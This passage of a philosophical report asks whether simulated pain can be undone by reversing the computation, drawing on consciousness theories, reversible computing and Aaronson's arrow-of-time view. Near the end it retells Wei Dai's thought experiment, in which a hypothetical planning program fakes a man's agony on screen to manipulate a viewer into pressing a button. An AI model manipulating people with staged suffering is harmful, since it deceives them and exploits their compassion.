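A deeper problem, according to Elliott, is that one person makes almost no difference to what is typical of millions. If a tall man from Los Angeles traded places with a short New Yorker, the average height in each city would change by a few dozen nanometres. We can define an artificial state that is agony in everyone except the cook and contentment in the cook. Its typical causes and effects are almost exactly those of pain, so the statistics don't settle whether she is in pain when she is in agony or when she is content. Elliott thinks functionalists should repair the theory rather than abandon it, and one repair he considers would favour natural states over artificial combinations like this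 one.

Lewis insisted that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so he can't reply that the population determines only what we call a state, while something inside the person determines how it feels. If he is right, an operator could examine every step inside the burn module and still not know whether it hurt.

Other philosophers include less of the causal role in pain itself. Nelkin's *Reconsidering Pain* (1994) defines a pain as a sensation together with an immediate judgement that the sensation represents harm to the body. On this account, distress and the desire for relief are normal effects of pain but not parts of it, so a module that contained the sensation and the judgement would contain a pain. But it might not contain much that was bad, because the distress would come later, in the rest of the cook's mind.

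### Broadcasts, loops and integrated information

Neuroscientists who study consciousness disagree about how widely information has to spread through the brain before a person feels anything. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, many specialised processes work unconsciously, and you become conscious of something only when your brain makes it available to most of them at once. In a table in A&O's *Consciousness*, Anil Seth and Tim Bayne call the two stages of this process ignition, a sudden surge of activity that sustains itself, and broadcast.

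The theory explains why people can process much without noticing it. A word flashed too briefly for people to see can still affect how fast they respond to the next word, but it doesn't set off the same widespread surge. By this reasoning, the burn module's five seconds of work would be unconscious. If the cook feels anything, she feels it when the message reaches her workspace, after the process that the operator plans to reverse has finished.

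Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory places experience earlier. He thinks you consciously see something when later areas of the visual cortex send signals back to earlier ones, whether or not you can report it. Supporters often cite an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. People who glimpsed a grid of twelve letters could name only about four. But when a tone just afterwards signaled which row to report, they could name most of that row, whichever it was. They seem to have seen more than they could report. Workspace theorists reply that the brain may have held the other letters unconsciously until the tone.

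If Lamme is right and pain resembles vision, a loop of signals inside the burn module could be painful even if the rest of the cook's mind had no access to it. However, most of the evidence for his theory comes from vision, and visual experiences need not be unpleasant. A local loop might therefore be enough to produce the felt heat of a burn but not its unpleasantness.

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory allows even more isolation. It measures how strongly a system as a whole constrains its own past and future, beyond what its parts do separately. The result, Φ, is supposed to be the system's degree of consciousness, and it can be high even if nothing outside the system ever responds. A small module could therefore have an experience if it contained enough feedback, but not if its signals only moved forwards, even if it sent the cook the same message. *On the ethics of constructing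 conscious AI* (Edelman, 2022) mentions such "zombie networks" as one way to build machines that can't suffer.

But integrated information theory does little to support the argument about undoing pain. Its supporters look for Φ in the hardware, not in the program. They expect a person simulated on an ordinary computer to feel next to nothing, so on their view a pain isn't a computation and premise 1 is false. They also hold that when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. If the module's hardware is tightly connected inside but joined to the rest of the cook by one thin link, the module and the rest of her could be two separate conscious systems, in which case any pain in the module would not be hers.

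### Islands of awareness

Surgeons and laboratories have cut some brain tissue off from everything else. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) uses the term "island of awareness" for a conscious stream that sensory input doesn't shape and that can't produce any movement. Some patients come close to this temporarily. Ketamine can block surgical patients' senses and leave them unresponsive while they have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome can cause complete paralysis and block much of sensation, and some patients later recall having been vividly conscious. These patients show that a mind can stay conscious with little contact with the outside world, but they still have the rest of a mind, which the burn module would lack.

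A closer comparison is hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons disconnect a damaged hemisphere but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. Seth told Scientific American that scientists know very little about what happens inside it afterwards. One child's brain scan showed activity in the disconnected hemisphere during a task. The researchers couldn't explain the activity, but the surgeons may have left a few connections intact.

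Smaller pieces of cortex look less promising. Bayne and colleagues describe experiments on slabs of cortex that researchers had cut off from the rest of the brain. A slab of 10 by 6 millimetres was mostly quiet, with a burst of activity every 10 to 30 seconds. A slab of 30 by 20 millimetres settled into a slow rhythm of about one wave a second, like that of dreamless sleep. The slabs may have been quiet because they no longer received stimulation from deeper parts of the brain.

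An operator would need to know what that stimulation does. It may only switch the cortex on, in which case an electrode could replace the deeper structures. Or activity in those structures may be part of consciousness itself. A burn module would then need its own version of them, and the operator would have to reverse the activity in them too.

Researchers could test an island by stimulating it with a magnetic pulse and measuring how complex the electrical response is. In people, a complex response is a good sign of consciousness. But Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, question whether it means the same thing in isolated tissue. Scientists validated the measure by comparing it with other signs of consciousness in people and animals, and an island gives no other signs to compare it with.

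### Parts of experience, or one field?

If the burn module did produce a pain and nothing else, that experience would be very unusual. People normally feel a burn while they also see a kitchen, hear a radio and worry about the omelette. In 2000 John Searle contrasted two pictures of how these experiences fit together. On the building-block picture, the whole experience is made of smaller ones, each with its own basis in the brain. Searle objected that someone who was otherwise completely unconscious could then have an experience of red and nothing else, which he found hard to believe. He preferred the unified-field picture, on which your brain produces a single field of consciousness when you wake up, and a burn then changes that field. On this picture, the pain can't exist apart from the field, just as a crease can't exist apart from a sheet.

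Tim Bayne has defended a similar approach, in which scientists should first explain what makes a creature conscious at all and then explain its particular experiences. Barry Dainton starts from the experiences instead. He thinks they form a single stream because the person experiences them together, a relation he calls co-consciousness. A pain would then be a real part of the stream, which makes it easier to imagine a pain without the rest of the stream.

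Geoffrey Lee argued in 2014 that the building-block metaphor combines several distinct claims, and that someone who rejects the unified field doesn't have to accept them all. Two of these claims are that a pain is a genuine part of an experience and that it could exist alone. The first could be true without the second, just as a keystone is part of an arch but stays up only because the other stones are there.

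For someone who accepts the building-block picture in full, a pain with no other experience is a single block. A field theorist could allow it only as a complete field containing only pain. So the two sides may disagree less about whether a lone pain is possible than about how much machinery it would take. If Searle is right, the burn module needs everything that makes a creature awake, which is much more than the wiring that responds to burns. Direct evidence either way is hard to find, because anyone who reports a lone pain has to remember it and put it into words, by which time they are having other experiences.

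Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, adds a self to the list of requirements. He gives four necessary conditions for suffering: the system must be conscious, it must have a conscious model of itself, a negative state must become part of that model, and the system must be unable to experience the state as a mere representation. During a migraine, for example, you can tell yourself that it is only activity in your brain, but it still seems to be a real and awful thing happening to you. On this account, a burn module might contain pain, but it couldn't make the cook suffer until something from it entered her model of herself. Metzinger offers the four conditions as a working concept and doesn't claim that they are sufficient. As a precaution, he would still give moral consideration to any system that can activate even a rudimentary self-model.

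### Suffering subroutines

Programmers often write processes that affect the rest of a program only through their output. A subroutine, for example, is a piece of code that takes some inputs, does a specific job and often returns a result. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, asks whether some subroutines could suffer without the larger system knowing. He takes the idea seriously because he sees no sharp line between people and simpler processes, only differences in complexity, but he is undecided about how much such suffering would matter.

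Tomasik uses the China brain to answer the objection that you would know if part of your mind were in pain. In this example, the citizens of China form a brain by telephoning one another, much as people do by passing slips of paper in Aaronson's example. A functionalist should say that the resulting brain is conscious. The citizens are conscious, but the brain knows nothing about their minds, so they could be exhausted and miserable while the brain was happy and relaxed.

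If a citizen in the China brain has a toothache but still makes the right calls at the right times, the toothache hurts even though it makes no difference to the China brain. This is a strong reason to think that a process can be in pain even if it affects a larger mind only through its output. But the pain is the citizen's, not the China brain's, and the citizen has a whole mind to feel it with, which the burn module lacks.

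For simpler processes, Tomasik thinks that isolation makes it harder to say what is going on. A few neurons firing in a brain could mean "I like this" or "bananas are yellow", and only their effects on the rest of the brain can show which. He compares the problem to asking whether a boulder on a beach is a table or a chair. Adding a backrest would make it more of a chair, and adding a tablecloth and salt shakers would make it more of a table. He therefore suggests valuing a process by adding up all the ways to interpret it:

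value of a process = sum of (value of each interpretation × its plausibility)

Suppose agony has a value of −100 and a harmless report of damage has a value of 0. If "agony" is a 2 per cent plausible description of the burn module and "harmless report" is a 98 per cent plausible one, the module's value is −2. If engineers connected the module to fear, memory and a wish to escape, "agony" might become 50 per cent plausible, and the module's value would fall to −50. Many people will object that a burn either hurts or doesn't, however plausible an observer finds each description. Tomasik disagrees because he regards mental states as labels that people apply to physical systems, not basic facts about those systems.

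Tomasik applies the same reasoning to processes that lose the competition in a global workspace. Suppose you look at a garden hose, and one group of neurons pushes you to see a snake and run away, but another group wins and you see a hose. If the losing group only proposed an interpretation, it may have had no stake in the result. But if it had already begun to raise your heart rate and teach you to avoid the lawn, Tomasik finds it fairer to say that it wanted you to escape and didn't get what it wanted. In this report's terms, those effects are side effects, and an operator needs a process that has none. So this reason for thinking that a process suffered is weaker when the process is easier to reverse by itself.

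In another essay on Reducing Suffering, mostly written in 2013, Tomasik argued that if your conscious mind receives the same inputs, it doesn't matter to you which algorithm produced them. But the algorithm could still matter to others, such as the citizens who make up the China brain. By 2016 he thought his argument was slightly inadequate, partly because it assumed we already know which processes count as you.

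### Could something else do pain's job?

If a mind could get all the benefits of pain without suffering, an engineer could give the cook a module that only informs her about burns, and there would be nothing to undo. In 2020 Aman Agarwal and Shimon Edelman argued that a conscious machine could work this way. Starting from Metzinger's conditions, they concluded that the machine would need a model of itself and negative states in order to learn, and that it would work badly if it was always aware that its experiences were representations. So they proposed to keep all three conditions but have the machine identify with the bare awareness present in every experience, as some advanced meditators say they do, instead of with its self-model. They expected that pain would still occur and guide the machine, but that the machine wouldn't regard the pain as its own.

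Edelman has since rejected this conclusion. He and Agarwal had compared the machine's negative states to breathing, which continues whether or not you identify with it. He now points out that when you can't get enough air, breathing stops being impersonal and becomes an overpowering feeling, because you have to act at once. He also thinks that a self-model helps a system work out which of its parts caused a mistake, and that a system that treats its mistakes as "nobody's fault" won't learn much from them.

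His objection is plausible for creatures like us, but it doesn't show that every learner has to suffer. In Seymour's model of learning from pain, receiving the number 8 improved the cook's predictions, whether or not anyone experienced it as their own pain. Edelman cites evolutionary simulations in which agents did better with both positive and negative states than with positive ones alone. These results support the use of negative signals, but they can't show that the signals have to hurt.

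Edelman also describes what would turn information about damage into pain. You can ignore your character's health display in a video game because it has little to do with your own body. If someone wired it to your vital organs, losing points would hurt. He thinks a system feels the loss of a resource only if the loss unavoidably affects the whole system and makes its present state aversive. On this view, a burn module that only reports an urgency of seven is like the game's display. But Edelman's condition concerns how strong the effect is, not how many routes it takes. If the cook's mind had to drop everything whenever the message arrived, a single wire might be enough. The pain would then begin with the message, as it does on the workspace theory, and clearing the module's interior wouldn't undo it.

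### The integration dilemma

These theories seem to create a dilemma for anyone who wants to reverse a pain by itself. If pain needs integration, a process isolated enough to reverse is not a pain. If pain doesn't need integration, an isolated pain is possible, but human pain may still not be isolated.

The first half of the dilemma depends on what a pain has to be integrated with. Suppose the engineer builds a second burn module with a small mind inside. This mind has its own attention, a few seconds of memory, a simple model of itself and a strong wish for the burning to stop. Its processes all affect one another. After five seconds, the module sends the cook the same message as before, "let go, urgency seven."

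| Theory | The simple module | The module with a small mind |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's rule | A pain if its state is pain in the appropriate population | The same, though its state also has many of pain's usual effects inside the module |
| Global workspace | Unconscious until the message goes out | Conscious if the small mind has its own workspace |
| Recurrent processing | Possibly conscious if it contains loops | Probably conscious |
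| Integrated information | Conscious if its hardware has enough feedback | The same |
| Unified field | Unconscious unless it produces a field | Conscious if the small mind has a field of its own |
| Metzinger's conditions | No suffering, because it has no self-model | Possible suffering |

The parts of the second module are thoroughly integrated with one another, but the module affects the cook only through its output. On most of these theories, it could be in pain. An operator who had recorded its inputs could also clear its intermediate states, because nothing else in the cook's mind has used them. So a process can be well integrated internally and still be reversible.

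But the small mind's pain has taken over its attention and filled its memory, so the operator has to reverse all of that too, which means reversing the whole of a very small person. The pain has still not been separated from the mind that feels it. The engineer has spared the cook the burn only by making someone else feel it, which is no improvement. The dilemma still holds if "integration" means integration with the mind that feels the pain.

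The engineer could try to make the pain the cook's own by widening the link. If the small mind sent her a hundred messages a second and received as many back, the two might gradually become one mind, and the burn would distract her, frighten her and change what she remembered. Tomasik wouldn't expect this to happen at an exact point, because he thinks the boundaries of an agent are often arbitrary. Each new connection would make it more reasonable to call the pain hers, but would also give the operator one more thing to trace and undo.

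The other half of the dilemma makes an isolated pain more plausible. If Lamme is right, or if experience is made of independent blocks, a simple loop could hurt by itself. Someone could then design minds in which each pain was a sealed loop with a single output, and premise 2 would be true of those minds, but it still wouldn't be true of an ordinary cook. Even if a loop in her cortex hurts by itself, it is connected to her attention, and she loses count of the eggs while it is still running.

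## If a whole simulated mind is run backwards, what does it experience?

The links between a pain and the rest of a mind stop an operator from reversing the pain by itself, but not from reversing the whole mind. If the burn has affected everything the cook thought and did that morning, the operator can reverse all of it together, including the kitchen and the customers.

### Drawing the boundary around everything

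Premise 2 holds once the boundary is this large. The pain can have any number of side effects inside the boundary, because the operator reverses those too, and only what the operator copies out crosses the boundary. The operator also doesn't need to know which steps are the pain. Even Aguirre's djinn, who simulates a brain's matter without understanding its computation, could run such a simulation backwards.

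Running the whole mind backwards also undoes the rest of the cook's morning. Suppose the hour contained 10 units of suffering from the burn and 4 units of enjoyment from a song on the radio and a customer's joke. If undoing an experience cancels it, reversal changes the total from −6 to 0. But if the song and the joke had given her 12 units of enjoyment, reversal would change the total from +2 to 0 and leave her worse off.

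An outsider can still keep a result from the hour, as Bennett's machine keeps its answer. The two forum participants who disagreed about whether the Riemann case is fully reversible seem to have been talking about different systems. On an ordinary computer, the room returns exactly to its starting state, but the room and the operator's memory together do not. If mathematicians then use the proof, its effects spread, and an operator who wanted to remove them all would again have to enlarge the system being reversed.

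So premises 2 and 3 are fairly safe for a sealed, reversible simulation. If premise 1 is also true, the argument depends on premise 4, and therefore on what the cook feels, if anything, while the machine runs backwards.

### Corbin and Finney on the way back

In *Reversible Computation and Experience*, posted to an internet mailing list in May 2001, Lee Corbin argued that a computer running a conscious program would be just as conscious of an experience when "un-calculating" it as when calculating it. He reasoned that the backward run is exactly what would happen if the arrow of time pointed the other way, and that no one is in a position to say which way time is really going. Un-experiencing something pleasant would therefore be just as much fun as experiencing it, and by the same reasoning, un-experiencing torture would be just as bad as experiencing it.

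This is convincing if the whole universe runs backwards, because every clock and cooling cup of coffee would run backwards too. But the operator's machine runs backwards in a world that still runs forwards. The coffee on the operator's desk cools during both runs, so only the forward run goes in the same direction as its surroundings. Corbin could reply that the simulation is sealed, so the coffee can't affect what the cook feels. That seems right, but it is a claim about what experience depends on, and the symmetry of physics doesn't establish it.

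A film of the planets played backwards still obeys Newton's laws, but a program played backwards usually follows different rules. For example, the cook's attention step subtracts when run forwards and adds when run backwards. If she is conscious because a particular program is running, Corbin needs a reason to think that the inverse program would also make her conscious.

Corbin was answering Hal Finney, identified by the address on his messages and by Corbin's later replies, who had suggested they "un-ask" the question because it might not be meaningful. In *Re: Reversible Computation and Experience*, Finney (2001) now said that what it feels like to have memories erased instead of stored was a good question, but he doubted that anyone could find the answer. If you ask the cook after the machine has reversed a step, she will answer as though the step had never happened. You can't ask her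 during the backward run, because your question would be a new input and the machine would stop retracing its steps.

Finney described a similar problem in a 1997 post that Corbin (2001) quotes in *What we remember of our conscious experience*. In Finney's example, a brain simulation is divided among many processors. To save time, each processor predicts the signals it will receive and runs ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor restores its earlier state and starts again. The discarded work might include experiences, but the simulated person would sincerely deny having had them. This simulation is reset rather than run backwards, but the cook's silence about the backward run is no better evidence of a lack of experience than this person's denials.

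### Aaronson's arrow of time

Aaronson explores the possibility that the cook feels nothing, whether the simulation runs forwards or backwards. On this view, a conscious system has to "participate fully in the Arrow of Time", which means it must keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into stable, large-scale records that nobody can undo. In this process, which physicists call decoherence, a quantum system interacts with its surroundings until information about it has spread so widely that its alternative histories, or branches, can no longer interfere with one another. An operator who can reverse a quantum simulation perfectly has prevented decoherence, so on this view the simulation isn't conscious.

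Aaronson says he has no argument from first principles that convinces even him, but he likes the view because one assumption would resolve many puzzles. For example, he suggests that you wouldn't survive if someone emailed a description of your brain to Mars and killed the original, because your consciousness may depend on microscopic details that nobody could measure without destroying your brain. Another puzzle is whether you are a Boltzmann brain, a chance fluctuation in the distant future that has your present thoughts and then freezes. On this view you aren't, because such a brain wouldn't take part in the arrow of time and so wouldn't be conscious.

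Aaronson also has a moral argument, based on Schrödinger's cat, which is in a quantum combination of alive and dead. To prove that the cat was ever in this combination, an experimenter would need control precise enough to also turn the dead state back into the living one. Aaronson asks in what sense the cat was then dead. This argument works well for death, because permanence is part of what people normally mean by it, but less well for pain, because you still had a toothache even if a dentist cured it after a minute.

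Aaronson treats decoherence as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and he doesn't claim that the brain is a quantum computer. He also doesn't think that giving off heat is enough. Many processes in a laptop are irreversible, but an outsider could read the voltages in its circuits, copy its state and predict its responses without knowing anything about those processes. He calls this a clean digital abstraction layer. Nobody knows whether brains have one, and he says that if they do, his view is wrong.

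It follows that a cook simulated on an ordinary computer would feel nothing, even if the computer gave off heat and nobody ever ran it backwards. Aaronson's view doesn't show that reversal removes suffering, because it implies that the simulation had none to begin with. On his view, a cook's pain would have to be more than a computation, so premise 1 would be false.

A commenter who signs as wolfgang asked Aaronson about a case where reversal is possible but uncertain. Suppose that photons leave a thinking quantum computer through a channel with a mirror at the far end. A radioactive device randomly sets the mirror either to send the photons back, which keeps the machine reversible, or to let them escape into space for good. Is the machine conscious half the time? If the channel is long enough, the cook could burn her finger and recover before any photon reached the mirror, and whether the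 burn had hurt would depend on something that happened afterwards.

Aaronson called this the hardest question so far. He answered that if someone could have restored reversibility, that suggests the machine isn't conscious, whichever way the mirror turns. He accepted that if aliens could enclose the earth in a perfectly reflecting boundary, then humans were never conscious, even if the aliens never come. But he preferred to say that since we are conscious, his view is wrong if aliens could do this. He doubted that they could, because real mirrors would fall apart or leak long before the branches came back together.

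People at the talk asked Aaronson about a universe with a boundary that reflects everything, where every record would eventually come back and so nothing would be irreversible. He replied that our universe seems to be expanding in a way that carries some records out of reach forever. He accepted that you might have to look billions of years ahead to be certain whether something had met his condition. This is a serious drawback, because it makes the pain of a burn today depend on the future of the universe.

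One reader of the talk suggested a less demanding condition. Suppose the simulated cook's brain continually dumps waste information into a large store, much as a real brain gives off heat. For her, thinking is irreversible, because her brain would stop working if the waste came back. After an hour, the operator either empties the store into space or runs the cook and the store back together. The hour was the same in both cases and was over before the operator did either, so she can't have been conscious in only one of them.

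This seems better, because it keeps the link to the arrow of time without making the present depend on the future. But the total is no longer zero, since the cook suffers during the forward run. Whether she suffers again during the backward run depends on what sets the direction of her time. If it is set by the direction in which her store fills up, it is the same in both runs, but if it is set by the order in which the machine goes through her states, she runs backwards in the second.

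### Deutsch's observer

Aaronson opens his talk with a story he heard from the physicist John Preskill. In the far future, people build a quantum computer with human-level intelligence and ask it to factor a very large number. Then they ask whether it felt itself split into many copies that later merged. The computer replies that it might have known before, but now it can't remember.

In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch described an observer who could leave evidence behind. He wanted to test the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch, against the idea that an observation makes only one result real. The observer is in a sealed laboratory that an operator can control as precisely as a quantum computer. The experiment has four steps:

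1. An atom starts in an equal combination of "up" and "down". The observer looks at it and sees one or the other, which gives (|up, saw up⟩ + |down, saw down⟩)/√2.
2. The observer writes a note, "I have seen one definite result", without mentioning which. The words are the same in both branches, so the note doesn't become entangled with the atom.
3. The operator keeps the note and reverses the observation. The atom returns to (|up⟩ + |down⟩)/√2, and the observer forgets the result.
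4. The operator applies a Hadamard gate to the atom and measures it.

The measurement will give the same answer every time if both branches existed and have merged again, but it will give that answer only half the time if looking at the atom made it settle on one result.

A note that recorded the result would ruin the experiment because it would differ between branches and so stay entangled with the atom, like a temporary qubit that a program fails to uncompute. An outsider who wants to reverse a quantum simulation perfectly can therefore keep only what is the same in every branch. In the Riemann case, the operator could keep a record that the author found a proof if every branch contained one, but could safely keep the full text only if it were identical in every branch.

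Suppose the atom determines which of the cook's hands touches the pan. She writes "one of my hands hurts", and the operator keeps the note and runs the kitchen backwards to its starting state. The cook now has two healthy hands and no memory of a burn, but her note still exists outside the simulation. If her experience is anything like ours, the note was true when she wrote it. This is a strong argument against the idea that fully reversing a simulation means nobody suffered while it ran forwards.

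Aaronson would have to deny that the cook felt anything, because the operator can make her branches interfere. Her note doesn't change this, since a few escaping bits wouldn't be enough to make her conscious. A commenter called N objected that a simulated person would talk about her experience whether or not she had any, so her reasons for talking about it would have nothing to do with being conscious. Aaronson replied that a simple chatbot can also claim to be conscious, and that an outsider could copy the simulated person's code and trace how it produced each answer. This may be a reason to distrust the cook's note, but it doesn't explain why a burn would stop hurting when someone can trace it.

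Nobody can yet run Deutsch's experiment on an observer capable of writing such a note. Even if someone could, the note would be evidence only about the forward run. The cook can't write a second note about the reversed run, because writing it would interrupt the reversal.

### Does only the forward run count?

Perhaps the cook suffers during the forward run but not during the backward one. In the forward run she forms memories, and the burn causes pain, which distracts her. In the backward run she loses those memories, and she stops being distracted while her finger still hurts. She holds her finger under the tap, then it hurts, and then it touches the pan. This matters particularly to a functionalist, because pain's usual effects now come before it and its usual causes come after it.

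In the backward run, each state determines the next as strictly as in the forward run. If the operator changed the cook's pain from 5 to 4 halfway through the backward run, the rest of that run would come out differently. So the states still depend on one another, but now the injury depends on the pain. Someone who counts only the forward run as experience has to explain why the direction of dependence matters when both runs go through the same states, linked in the same pairs.

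Finney's later *RE: The Time Deniers* (2005) could help them. Finney suggested that causes and effects have a direction only where there is an arrow of time. If particle A hits B and B then hits C, you could just as easily say that C made B hit A, because the laws of motion work equally well in reverse. But some processes are much easier to run in one direction. Many motions would scramble an egg, but unscrambling it requires every particle to move in exactly the right way. Finney thought brains were similar. If you slightly disturbed the random motion of the molecules in the cook's brain before the burn, she would still burn her finger and feel it. If you made an equally small disturbance at the end of the hour and then ran everything back, her memories wouldn't be undone in the right order.

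This is probably the best physical reason for counting only the forward run. However, it concerns what would happen if someone disturbed the cook, and nobody does in a successful reversal. She goes through exactly the same states in the backward run as in the forward run, so for this reason to hold, her pain would have to depend partly on how she would have responded to a disturbance that never happened.

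In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a computer simulates a man's experience out of order. Corbin pointed out that this differs from reversal. If the man's states are A, B, C, D and E, Egan's computer runs D to E, then C to D, and so on, so each slice still runs forwards. A reversible computer running backwards goes through E, D, C, B and A. If only forward runs produce experience, an operator who simulates an hour of torture as sixty one-minute slices, starting with the last, still inflicts nearly all of it.

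The operator can make the slices shorter until each one is a single step of the program. Every step still runs forwards, but no feeling could fit inside one because, as Corbin remarked, a feeling is itself a rather long computation. Someone who thinks only forward runs count has to say whether the suffering disappears as the slices shrink, and roughly when. They might say it fades once a slice is too short to hold a moment of pain, perhaps a few tenths of a second. That would be reasonable, but it would make the direction of each step matter less than they first claimed.

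### Reversed pain is not pleasure

If the backward run cancels the forward run, something has to make up for 10 units of suffering. It's tempting to think that pain played backwards becomes a kind of pleasure, just as subtraction undoes addition. But reversing the order of a series of numbers doesn't change their signs. Suppose the cook's burn lasts for three minutes:

| What the operator does | Suffering in each minute | Total |
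|---|---|---|
| Runs the burn forwards | 2, 5, 3 | 10 |
| Runs the burn backwards, if this hurts | 3, 5, 2 | 10 |
| Replaces the pain with equally strong pleasure | −2, −5, −3 | −10 |

To produce the last row, the machine would have to go through states in which the cook enjoys what is happening and wants it to continue. Those states were never part of the burn, so this would be a new computation rather than a reversal. Corbin likewise says that un-experiencing enjoyment is not "un-fun".

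Some feelings depend on how pain changes, so a backward run might feel different from a forward one. Relief, for example, is what people feel when pain eases, and pain that worsens in the forward run eases in the backward run. In the cook's case, though, the pain goes from 0 up to 5 and back to 0, so it rises and falls by the same amount in both directions. The difference would matter more if the operator stopped the torture at its worst moment and reversed it from there, because the pain would then only fall. Even so, the whole backward run would be relief only if suffering consisted entirely of pain getting worse, which can't be right because a steady toothache also hurts.

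A defender of cancellation could drop the idea that the reversal feels good and say that only the final state matters, so nothing bad has happened overall if the machine ends up as it began. But then the cook should have no preference, beforehand, between an hour of torture followed by reversal and an hour with the machine switched off, which is hard to believe.

### Counting the runs

The answers differ in more than the total suffering for one round trip, so the table also covers cases where the operator never reverses the machine or runs the hour again after reversing it. The figures are units of suffering, where a forward run would normally contain 10.

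| View | Forward only | Forward, then back | Forward, back, forward again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions count | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Only forward runs count | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Repeated runs count once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reversible processes have no experience | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A backward run cancels a forward run | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Wei Dai and Paul Christiano touched on the view that repeated runs count only once when they discussed the distant future of computing. Christiano had argued that a civilisation using reversible computers would need very little negentropy, the physical resource that a computer uses up when it erases data. Dai asked whether this assumed that running a computation a second time has no moral value. He pointed out that a civilisation with more negentropy could drive its computations forward faster and complete more runs in the same time. Christiano agreed and estimated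 how much faster it could go, but he didn't argue for the assumption.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues against a similar view about copies, which he calls Unification. It holds that if two brains are in exactly the same state, there is only one experience between them. The opposite view, Duplication, holds that there are two. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere already. Under Unification, you could then never cause any pain, because an identical experience would exist whatever you did. Unification also implies that your own brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it happened to enter a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

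These are good reasons to count copies separately, but a reversal isn't quite a copy. To find out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom imagines splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise and sliding insulation between the halves. He thinks the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, because only then could each half respond differently. It's not clear how to apply this to a mind that is run forward and then backward, because the two runs are independent in only one direction. A change to the forward run would also change the backward run, which starts where the forward run stopped. But the operator could change the backward run without affecting the forward run, which is already over.

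It is also debatable whether the backward run is a repeat, since it contains the same states as the forward run but follows different rules. If a repeat has to match in both, someone who counts repeated runs once could still reach a total of 20.

The choice between these views matters even if nobody deliberately reverses anything. In his reply to Corbin, Finney pointed out that some reversible computers step backwards by chance. They drift back and forth, as molecules do, and go over each part of the calculation many times before reaching the answer. If such a machine steps forwards 51 per cent of the time, it takes about 50 steps for each step of progress, roughly 25.5 forwards and 24.5 back. The cook would remember a single burn whichever view is right, but a burn with 10 units of suffering would add up to about 500 units if both directions count, 255 if only forward steps count and 10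 if repeats count once.

Corbin counted every step as experience. He said that if he and Finney enjoyed the same party but only Corbin's computer drifted, the party would have lasted longer for him, even though he wouldn't remember the extra time. Others on the list doubted that the machine was realistic. Eugene Leitl (2001) said that Finney's description of reversible computing made "absolutely no sense at all". Finney replied that he was using Bennett's model of "Brownian" computation, which Robert Bradbury (2001) thought was a poor model. Finney conceded that there are other ways to build a reversible computer but maintained that this one works in principle, and that our own universe might be running on one. He suggested that, if so, his readers might have un-read and re-read his message half a dozen times.

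A designer can reduce the drift by using more energy to push the machine forwards. If 75 per cent of its steps go forwards, it takes two steps on average to make one step of progress, so the burn adds up to 20 units if steps in both directions count and 15 if only forward steps do. If repeated suffering matters, it is cruel to save energy by letting the machine drift, because the people it simulates suffer more.

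An operator who has already run the hour of torture faces a simpler choice, because the forward run is in the past. Leaving the after-effects aside, the operator should reverse the machine only if cancellation is more likely than a second hour of suffering. Cancellation seems less likely, because Corbin only has to claim that the same states still hurt in the opposite order, while a defender of cancellation has to find 10 units of good in a run that contains nothing pleasant.

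## Can a pain process be replaced by another with the same output?

An engineer who doubts that reversing a pain helps anyone could try to prevent it instead, by replacing the cook's burn module with something that sends the same messages without hurting. If the module is output-mediated, it affects the rest of her mind only through its messages. A substitute that sends the same message at the same moment, whatever her finger touches, would therefore leave the rest of her mind unchanged. She would let go of the pan just as quickly, and she would still say that it hurt, because she bases her answer on the message.

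The engineer therefore can't learn from her answers whether the substitute hurts. If she doubts her own answer and concentrates on how her finger feels, that effort also happens in the rest of her mind, so the result is the same with either device.

### A substitute that leaves out a memory

The swap works only if the engineer has found everything the module does. Suppose the original module also adds each burn's strength to a register that stores the cook's fear of pans, and she uses a cloth whenever her fear is 5 or more. The engineer overlooks this and installs a substitute that only sends the message.

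| | Message during a burn of 5 | What she says | Fear afterwards | What she does the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original module | 5 | "That hurt" | 5 | Uses a cloth |
| Substitute | 5 | "That hurt" | 0 | Grabs the bare handle |

The two devices would seem equivalent to anyone who compared them for a single evening. The next morning, the cook with the substitute burns herself again, and from then on her day differs more and more from the one she would have had with the other device.

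The engineer can repair the substitute by making it change her fear too, but each repair gives it more to do. The work grows fastest if the rest of her mind influences the pain while it lasts. Suppose the substitute is a lookup table, which lists the right output for every possible input. If the module takes in one reading of damage on a scale of ten levels, the table needs ten entries. If it also takes in a reading from the rest of her mind ten times a second for five seconds, and each reading has ten possible values, the table needs an entry for every possible series of 50 readings. That makes 10⁵⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the earth, for each level of damage. Human pain is much more like the second case, because a memory task can weaken it while it is happening.

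### Lookup tables

In 2011 Wei Dai described an experiment in which convincing signs of pain come from something that doesn't seem to be in pain. You receive $100 to sit in a room with a screen, a red light and a button. A man on the screen, strapped to a chair, explains that he will be in agony whenever the light is on. Pressing the button stops the pain for a minute but costs you $10. He screams and struggles, and you press the button ten times. The experimenter then tells you that there was no such man, and that one of four processes produced the pictures and sound:

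- an extremely powerful general-purpose planning program, whose goal was to make you press the button
- a program with a model of your mind, which searched all possible videos for the one that would make you press most often
- a small team of simulated people with animation software, who think a million times faster than you do
- a giant lookup table of how a person would respond to every possible sensory input, connected to a virtual body.

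Dai expects you to agree to a second round and keep the money, because none of the four seems to feel pain when the light comes on. But he couldn't say how real pain differs from these processes at the level of bits or atoms. He considered defining pain as strong negative reinforcement in a conscious mind, but then nobody could define it without first solving the problem of consciousness.

Dai's example is good evidence that screaming doesn't prove pain, but of his processes, only the table is a substitute in the sense the engineer needs. The planner, the search program and the animators match a suffering man for ten minutes on one screen, and they would have produced a laughing man if that had made you press the button. The table responds as a person would to anything you might do. An argument that a process can have all the right outputs without the pain therefore has to rely on the table.

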